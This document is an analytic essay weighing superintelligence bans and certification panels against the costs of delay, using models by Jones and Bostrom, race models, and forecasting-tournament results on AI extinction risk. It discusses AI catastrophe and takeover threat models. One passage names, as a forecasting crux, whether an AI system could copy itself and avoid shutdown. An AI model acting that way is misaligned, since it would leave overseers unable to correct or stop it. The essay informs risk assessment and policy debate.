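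| Sanders–Casar bill | permanent | a new law | Congress |
| Sobel's bill | indefinite | a new law | Parliament |

Neither bill looks likely to pass soon. The Los Angeles Times reports that the American bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government said it wasn't the right approach. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, is due on 13 November 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says it is unlikely to go much further without the government's backing.

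## What delay and catastrophe would each cost

Whether any of these bans is worth having depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than going without superintelligence. A catastrophe would be far worse than a delay of a year or two on almost any assumptions. A permanent ban would be much closer to a catastrophe in how bad it is, and people alive today might even be better off accepting a large risk of catastrophe.

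### One year of deaths against everyone's death

The simplest way to compare the two mistakes is to count deaths among people alive now. *All countries*, a table of United Nations projections from the French demographic institute INED, lists a world population of about 8.3 billion in 2026 and a death rate of 7.7 per 1,000 people. That comes to about 64 million deaths in the year.

If superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, each year of delay would mean 64 million more deaths. Extinction would kill 8.3 billion people, 130 times as many. A one-year delay would therefore save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 0.77 percentage points. This figure comes from simple arithmetic on INED's numbers, not from a study.

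At current death rates, a year's delay could lead to at most 64 million deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. The real number would be lower, because no technology would stop every accident, murder and case of heart failure at once. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6.4 million more deaths, and it would break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points.

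These figures refer to how much the delay reduces the risk, which may be much less than the total risk. If a year of safety work cut the risk from 5% to 4%, it would save 83 million lives in expectation, more than the 64 million lost to the delay. If it cut the risk only to 4.9%, it would save 8.3 million, and going ahead would be better. So a pessimist who wants a year's delay has to explain what safety work would achieve in that year.

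Counting lives gives the death of a 90-year-old the same weight as the death of a child. This makes little difference if superintelligence would let both live for centuries. But if it would give the people it saved only ten more years each, while extinction took an average of 40 years from everyone, the delay would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points. The calculation also leaves out the illness and poverty that superintelligence might relieve, and including them would strengthen the case against delay. It leaves out everyone not yet born as well, and including them would make extinction worse.

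### Extra wealth and longer lives

The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. In his simpler model, they decide how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure Jones admits he made up. They should carry on as long as

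δ × v < g,

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's consumption of $40,000. The left side therefore starts at 6%, and the AI is worth running. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. When it reaches 10, they should stop.

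How soon that happens depends on γ, economists' measure of how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. If γ is 2, the value falls to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth. With γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance. With γ at 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, when they have accepted a 2% chance.

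The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2%, the left side starts at 12%, which is more than the 10% gain, so nobody should switch the AI on at any of these values of γ. Doubling the yearly risk, which is an invented number, can change the answer from running the AI for 40 years to never switching it on. The model is more useful for finding out what matters than for choosing a policy, and Jones doesn't claim otherwise.

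In his second model, all the risk comes at the moment people adopt the AI, and the alternative is never to adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
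| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption barely raises the acceptable risk, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. Longer lives raise it several times over, because they add years of life, which are also what extinction takes away. An optimist who tells a panel that AI will make everyone rich therefore gives it a fairly weak reason to take risks, but evidence that AI would greatly slow ageing would be a strong one.

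Jones treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people would disagree, which would lower the acceptable risk. He also leaves out safety research, though he says that delay may be best while it can still reduce the danger. Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's work, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, includes safety research. After fixing an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

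### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about delay twice and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the number of people who could live if humanity settled other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean that more than ten trillion people never live.

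Despite this apparent case for haste, Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically change when they are settled only by years or decades. If a good future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of what extinction would. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth about ten million years of delay.

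Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist and favours much greater haste. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because everyone alive will die fairly soon without much better medicine. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

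(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. In the permission-threshold formula, wrongly forbidding loses 1,360 years per person and wrongly permitting loses only 40. The usual asymmetry is reversed, and the refusal is the mistake that is 34 times worse.

The two papers are compatible. A century's delay would be trivial for a civilisation that lasts a billion years, but almost everyone alive today would die during it, so for them it would be nearly as bad as extinction. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people must balance extinction against death from old age and should put more emphasis on speed. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he says that the paper sets aside the analysis of future generations and leaves out other important factors. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless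 reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

Caring about future generations doesn't always favour caution, either. Jones describes a world in which the same number of people are born each year and AI would double their lifespans. The population would eventually double, so someone who cared equally about every generation would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. This differs from the result in *Astronomical Waste* because Jones's alternative is to go without AI forever, whereas Bostrom's is to get the technology later.

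### How long to wait

A choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom also asks how long existing people should wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year makes the launch safer, but some people die before it comes. The wait that gives them the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of launching today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g). When the fraction in the square brackets is 1 or less, they should launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

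| Risk of launching today | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

A long delay makes sense when the risk is high and safety research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

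The model makes haste look too attractive because it assumes a constant death rate of 1/40. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it means that over 200 million people die in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away, so fewer people would die during a wait of a few years than Bostrom's formula implies. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 11 years at the real death rate of 0.77%, instead of 8 months. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it would still be years.

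Bostrom adds refinements that move the date in both directions. People who care less about the distant future, or who dislike risking the years they already have, should generally wait longer. People should wait less if life after superintelligence would also be much more pleasant. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is completed, when researchers can study it directly, so he recommends reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before release. On this view, a certification panel that reviews finished systems would be meeting at about the right time. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep developers from completing a system until scientists broadly agreed that doing so was safe and the public strongly supported it.

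The best launch date differs from person to person. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, and Jones finds that people who consume little should accept more risk. Experts on a panel are likely to be healthy and well off, so they may find a long delay easier to accept than many of the people they are deciding for.

### The value of keeping a choice open

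Extinction is irreversible, whereas a panel that refuses a system can still approve it the next year. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. Tan explains in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) that, in the standard theory, a firm facing enough uncertainty should delay an irreversible investment until it knows more. Jones mentions similar work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who showed in 2023 that adopting a technology like AI later can be best if its harms are partly irreversible.

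People who die during the wait don't get another chance either, so waiting is worthwhile only if the panel learns enough from it. Releasing a system with a 2% chance of killing everyone would kill 166 million people in expectation. Studying it for another year would mean at most 64 million deaths, so the study is worth doing if it has at least a 39% chance of detecting a real danger, assuming it never finds a safe system dangerous. A study that missed two out of three dangers could lead to more deaths than it prevented, even though a 2% risk of extinction sounds intolerable.

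In Bostrom's more elaborate version, the people deciding start with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. As safety work proceeds, they run tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. Their best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. Bostrom adds that such tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. A panel that blocks systems after bad results but never releases them after good ones would lose part of that value.

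### Refusals that last too long or backfire

The argument from option value depends on the panel reconsidering. Bostrom doubts that it always would, and compares the problem to that of someone who resolves to swim but can't face the cold water. The people in charge may postpone the launch each time the date arrives, and their successors may have their own reasons for delay. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases and worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. A certification panel with worldwide authority would be such a body.

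For future generations, a permanent refusal might be almost as bad as extinction. Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2003 as one that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent refusal would fit that definition if humanity had no other way to reach a comparably good future. In that case, a refusal is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than the chance that it will become permanent. A refusal that lowers the risk by two percentage points but has a 3% chance of becoming permanent does more harm than good.

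Bostrom lists several other ways in which a pause could do harm:

- Enforcing it may require an apparatus of control that pushes society towards totalitarianism, a fear close to Ball's.
- An exemption for national security could move the work from companies to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research.
- The world would remain exposed for longer to pandemics, wars and the misuse of existing AI, which a more capable system might have helped to prevent.
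- Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance dangerously fast once it ended.

He calls these outcomes quite plausible but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so nobody can simply add them to the harm a refusal would do. They also can't all be at their worst together. A strict worldwide ban would make it hard for rivals to continue, but it would need a powerful enforcer and be hard to end. A loose ban would be easier to escape, so it would be less likely to be permanent but more likely to leave the work to the least careful developers.

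The form of the refusal also affects how long the delay lasts. If the leading developer voluntarily uses its lead for safety work, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, and Bostrom estimates that present leads are only a few months. He thinks a rule that permits superintelligence once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that regulators would struggle to write precise enough criteria. Still, a panel that rejects one system and sets a date for the next review is less likely to lead to a permanent ban than a law against the whole field.

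### When a rival won't wait

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected to the Statement, arguing that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Researchers have recently built two models of how such a rivalry changes what is lost by refusing.

Tan studies two competitors in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would ruin both, whoever caused it. Because neither can escape it by waiting, it doesn't affect their choice between waiting and going ahead, however bad it would be. Each therefore releases its system early, even when the expected result is a loss. A worse catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which they release at an expected loss. In such a race, a country that refuses to go ahead gives up the prize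 and gains almost no safety.

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two states choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which they treat as the safest option. Pausing is in each state's interest if the states think a loss of control would be bad enough compared with the value of winning. Two of the seven researchers have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement, but the group concedes that the conditions for a moratorium currently seem limited.

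The models' conclusions differ mainly because their assumptions do. Tan assumes that the rival is already racing and that second place is worth almost nothing. Roussel and colleagues let the value of winning vary, and find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning is worth less. A panel can't use either model to determine which description fits the United States and China.

If another country is sure to release an equally dangerous system at the same time, refusing to release one at home neither prevents extinction nor delays cures for the world. This removes the deaths from both sides of the break-even calculation. The decision then depends on who would end up with the power and whether the rival is more or less careful. An expert on machine learning may know something about the rival's safety methods but has no special insight into the politics.

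### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If extinction is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it might seem to justify forbidding anything. Someone might claim, for example, that a new toaster has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending the world. At those odds, the expected loss is less than a hundredth of a life if we count only the 8.3 billion people alive today. But if extinction would also prevent the 10²³ lives that Bostrom thought the Virgo Supercluster could support, the expected loss is 100 billion lives, and by this reasoning the toaster should be banned.

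This reasoning is flawed because it would also forbid banning the toaster, whose inventor might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of someday preventing an extinction if the business survives. Nobody has evidence that either possibility is more likely than the other, so they give no reason to ban or permit the toaster. A warning deserves weight when there is some evidence that permitting is more dangerous than refusing, and a large imagined loss is no substitute for that evidence.

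Vast benefits can also dominate the decision, but in favor of taking the risk. In Jones's model, if γ is 1 or less and AI would deliver infinite consumption, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers values of γ that cap the benefit of consumption. A similar cap on how much additional future lives count would stop tiny probabilities from dominating every decision. But where to set that cap would be a moral judgment, and people who think every life counts equally would reject any cap.

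The case for delaying superintelligence may not need such extreme reasoning. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5%, and in which 38% to 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. These estimates could be badly wrong. But if the danger is 5%, a year's delay that removed a fifth of it would be worthwhile even counting only people alive now. If the danger is closer to the 0.01% that Ball made up on the spot, removing all of it wouldn't justify a year's delay on the same basis, even if superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths. The case for waiting would then depend on future generations, and a panel that relied on them should say so.

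### What makes the asymmetry large, small or reversed

The permission threshold can be anywhere from one in a billion to 97%, depending on whose interests count, what superintelligence would do for them and how long a refusal lasts. The one-year figures in the table assume that a year of work would remove all of the danger. If it would remove only part of the danger, the threshold is higher.

| Who counts and what they would gain | Length of refusal | Catastrophe compared with a wrongful refusal | Permission threshold |
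|---|---|---|---|
| All generations for a billion years | one year | a billion times as bad | one in a billion |
| Existing people, with a tenth of deaths prevented | one year | 1,300 times as bad | 0.08% |
| Existing people, with all deaths prevented | one year | 130 times as bad | 0.8% |
| Jones's model with γ at 2, faster growth only | permanent | 19 times as bad | 4.9% |
| The same model with lifespans also doubled | permanent | 2.4 times as bad | 29% |
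| All generations, with no other route to as good a future | permanent | about equally bad | 50% |
| Existing people, with lives of 1,400 years | permanent | 0.03 times as bad | 97% |

The comparison depends most on how long the refusal lasts. If only existing people count and superintelligence would end nearly all death, a catastrophe is 130 times worse than a mistaken refusal that lasts a year, but much less bad than one that lasts forever. The second most important factor is whether superintelligence would lengthen lives or mainly make people richer, which is partly a question for biologists. Whether to count people who don't yet exist is a moral question, and counting them makes caution far more attractive when the refusal is short.

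Pessimists who appeal to unequal stakes usually assume a refusal would be short, since they say the world can always build superintelligence later. That is a good argument for a panel that will lift a refusal when someone shows it is mistaken. It is a much weaker argument for a panel with a one-sided veto, where objections can block permission but can't lift a refusal.

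## Whether worried experts or sceptics have forecast better

If pessimists about AI had a better forecasting record than optimists, a certification panel would have reason to believe them more, regardless of the stakes. So far, neither camp has a better record on extinction. In the largest comparison, experts predicted AI's progress better than a more sceptical group of generalist forecasters, but this is only weak evidence that the experts are better at predicting disaster.

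### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Williams, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics and usually no more than two years ahead. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers.

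Over four stages, participants forecast individually and then revised their forecasts in teams. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward participants, it used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030, which rewards participants for predicting the other experts' and superforecasters' forecasts.

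Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts below. A catastrophe means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
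| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100, so the groups disagree most about the near future. Members of each group also disagree a lot with one another. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, below the median superforecaster, while another quarter put it at 12% or more. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions.

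A certification panel would meet only if someone had built a powerful system, so forecasts that assume such a system exists would be more relevant to it. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

Months of discussion hardly brought the groups closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already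 believed. The format probably made persuasion harder. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the danger, which seems to favour the sceptics. In the top fifth by this measure, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. But the experts' figure comes from only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters beat experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another. It is therefore doubtful that success at this task shows skill at forecasting extinction.

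### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, chosen because its members strongly disagreed about the danger from AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a group of 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They forecast the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover.

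The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Arguments between the groups explain little of even these changes. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement.

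The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

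A surprising answer could matter much more than that average suggests. In the institute's example, a sceptic whose initial estimate is 1% thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would raise her estimate to 3.4%, and a no would lower it to 0.4%. A panel should pay attention if a declared sceptic reports that the answer to such a question was yes.

Both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next and how fast. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance to at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Because the sceptics also saw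 a substantial long-term risk, their reasons for permitting a system now may not apply to one built much later.

The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. No test in the next few years seems likely to decide between those starting points.

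### Disagreements about facts and about values

In *Why They Disagree* (2026; first version December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied the same dispute without bringing the opponents together. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the disagreements that led to the others.

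About 40% of the roots of disagreement concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that many well-behaved systems could contain the damage from a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks that such systems will eventually modify themselves and that humanity would get no second chance.

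This suggests that optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about how likely a catastrophe is, rather than how bad it would be. Experiments may settle some causal questions, and we will eventually learn whether some forecasts were right. But podcast guests who are asked whether AI could end humanity have little reason to say how many deaths from disease they would accept in exchange for another year of safety research. A panel would have to answer that question, so its members would probably be more divided over values than the guests are. The method also has trouble identifying values because speakers often don't state them, and the language models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about what is desirable.

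### The scores so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

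| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. But the same rapid improvement in AI models produced all four, so together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than a single result.

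Superforecasters came closer than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off. Specialists may tend to expect rapid change in their own fields, which would have helped their forecasts on AI because AI did change rapidly.

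In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert in its newer surveys was still substantially underestimating AI progress. A panel that asks experts when a dangerous ability will appear should therefore prepare for it to come earlier than their median answer.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual members beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

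The two camps' similar overall scores count against the claim that either has the better forecasters. But they aren't strong evidence that the camps are equally reliable about AI, because the scores also cover topics such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts only about the distant future. If the two camps predict much the same for the next few years, what happens in those years can't show which of them is right about 2100.

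### From better AI to human extinction

An expert who had predicted every one of those test results correctly would evidently understand how fast AI was improving. To estimate the risk of extinction, she would also have to judge whether such systems will pursue goals that conflict with ours, whether anyone will notice in time, and whether a hostile system could kill everyone. We can't use mathematics scores to check, for example, some tournament participants' argument that millions of people live so remotely that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them.

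The follow-up study's figures show that agreeing about AI's abilities would do little to bring the two groups' forecasts together. If an existential catastrophe requires AI that outperforms humans in nearly all fields, and everyone learned that such AI would certainly exist by 2100, the sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.12% to about 0.13% and the worried group's from 20% to about 23%, slightly widening the gap.

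However, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. If they now expect such AI sooner than they did in 2022, then by their own reasoning their estimate of 0.38% was too low. This is a good reason to revise their figure upwards, but it doesn't show that the experts' 3% was right.

Humanity's survival until 2030 would also be little evidence of which group forecast better. The superforecasters' median implied a 99.9999% chance that AI wouldn't cause extinction by then, and the experts' implied 99.98%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.0002.

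### Money and self-selection

Track records don't settle the matter, so each side has looked for reasons to distrust the other. Optimists who work for AI companies or own shares in them lose money when a panel refuses to certify a system. It is reasonable to be suspicious of them, because other industries have paid to spread doubt about the harm their products do.

How much an expert's stake in the outcome should count depends on what the expert says. Suppose an employee would call a safe system safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one safe 80% of the time. The employee's reassurance divides the odds of danger by only about 1.2 (0.95/0.80), but a warning multiplies them by four (0.20/0.05). For a campaigner with the opposite bias, approval would be more informative than a warning. It would be a mistake to exclude either of them, since both can provide strong evidence when they contradict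 their own side.

The charge of financial interest also has little bearing on the tournament, because most of its sceptics were superforecasters, chosen for their forecasting records rather than for jobs in the AI industry. Worried experts can have interests of their own, because a career in AI safety depends on funders who take the danger seriously. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the follow-up study, and its staff helped find the worried participants.

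Critics usually complain that pessimists are a self-selected group. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who keep repeating that belief. They add that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. The institute advertised for participants on the forum of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, in a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

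Because of self-selection, the proportion of safety researchers who are worried is weak evidence of how good the arguments for doom are. People who find those arguments unconvincing seldom make a career of studying them. The experts also read the same essays and attend the same meetups, which makes their opinions less independent. The pessimists may still be right, just as someone who becomes a seismologist because she already thinks earthquakes are dangerous is right about earthquakes.

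Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on short-term questions, where the safest guess is often that things will stay as they are. That may favour people who expect slow change, which works well on most subjects but may have misled them about AI. A panel therefore has some reason to discount both groups, and no obvious reason to discount one much more than the other.

### Whether the probabilities are any use

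Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments shouldn't base policy on such probabilities at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event closely resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, even though nobody has ever seen one hit the Earth, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There is no comparable theory for AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

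Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good forecasting record can't show that such a judgement is reliable. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. He therefore exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of detecting his exaggeration, and under another about a trillion. They suspect that uncertain forecasters give high numbers to be safe, because scoring rules severely penalise anyone who rates an event as impossible if it then happens.

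The phrasing of the question may matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds ("one in a million") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. In a comment on the institute's announcement, an employee said he would expect a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would be larger than the gap between the two groups, so a panel should ask for estimates in both forms.

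Molly Hickman, who helped run the tournament and later worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that a number is at least clearer than a word like "negligible", which Narayanan and Kapoor use. Her main example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave it a 34% chance of happening before 2023. By 11 February 2022, they had raised their estimate to 70%, while some commentators were still ruling out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

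The example shows that people can usefully forecast an unusual event, but those forecasters had a stream of news about troops and learned within weeks whether they were right. People forecasting extinction have neither advantage. Hickman also proposes that if AI progress keeps surprising people, we should trust them less when they call AI hype. The later scores support this advice for claims about the pace of AI, but not for claims about extinction.

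*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests a compromise. It describes a die with a star on one face and three other faces that may or may not have one. The known star justifies a belief of 1/6 that a star will come up, while the plausibility is 4/6 because it also counts the three uncertain faces. An expert who reported both figures would show a panel how much of her estimate reflected ignorance. If the panel's threshold for granting permission fell between the two figures, the decision would depend on who had the burden of proof.

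Narayanan and Kapoor would place that burden on the government, because they think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious argument about the legitimate use of power, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. The objection that nobody can justify an estimate of 5% applies equally to an estimate of 0.01%, and an optimist who tells a panel that the risk is negligible is also making a forecast.

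## Fears that a physics experiment could destroy the Earth

Physicists have had to decide several times whether an experiment might kill everyone. They answered the most serious warnings in detail but gave nobody a veto, and the experiments went ahead. Much of the reassurance about the particle colliders at Brookhaven and CERN came from similar collisions that had already occurred in nature, in enormous numbers, without disaster. No natural evidence about superintelligence is nearly as good.

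### Igniting the atmosphere

An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. It gets hot enough to start fusion, in which light atoms join and release more energy. Early in the American wartime bomb project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the fusion might spread beyond the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to Compton's later account, retold in Nautilus, they discussed whether an explosion could start runaway fusion in the hydrogen of the oceans or the nitrogen of the air.

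Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb for three years, thought the danger wasn't real, but in an article for the public he called the concern "very well taken" and said it needed detailed examination (Bethe, 1946). According to Time, he also told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

The fullest early analysis is a Los Alamos report that Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in 1946, a year after the first test. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The main loss comes from hot electrons, which give off radiation that escapes because air is so transparent. The three physicists compared gains and losses at different temperatures and made the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure, such as that nitrogen nuclei would fuse practically every time they collided.

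Even so, the losses were always larger. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, which the physicists found disquieting. But a fission bomb would have had to burn more than a hundred tonnes of fuel with perfect efficiency to make a large enough volume of air that hot.

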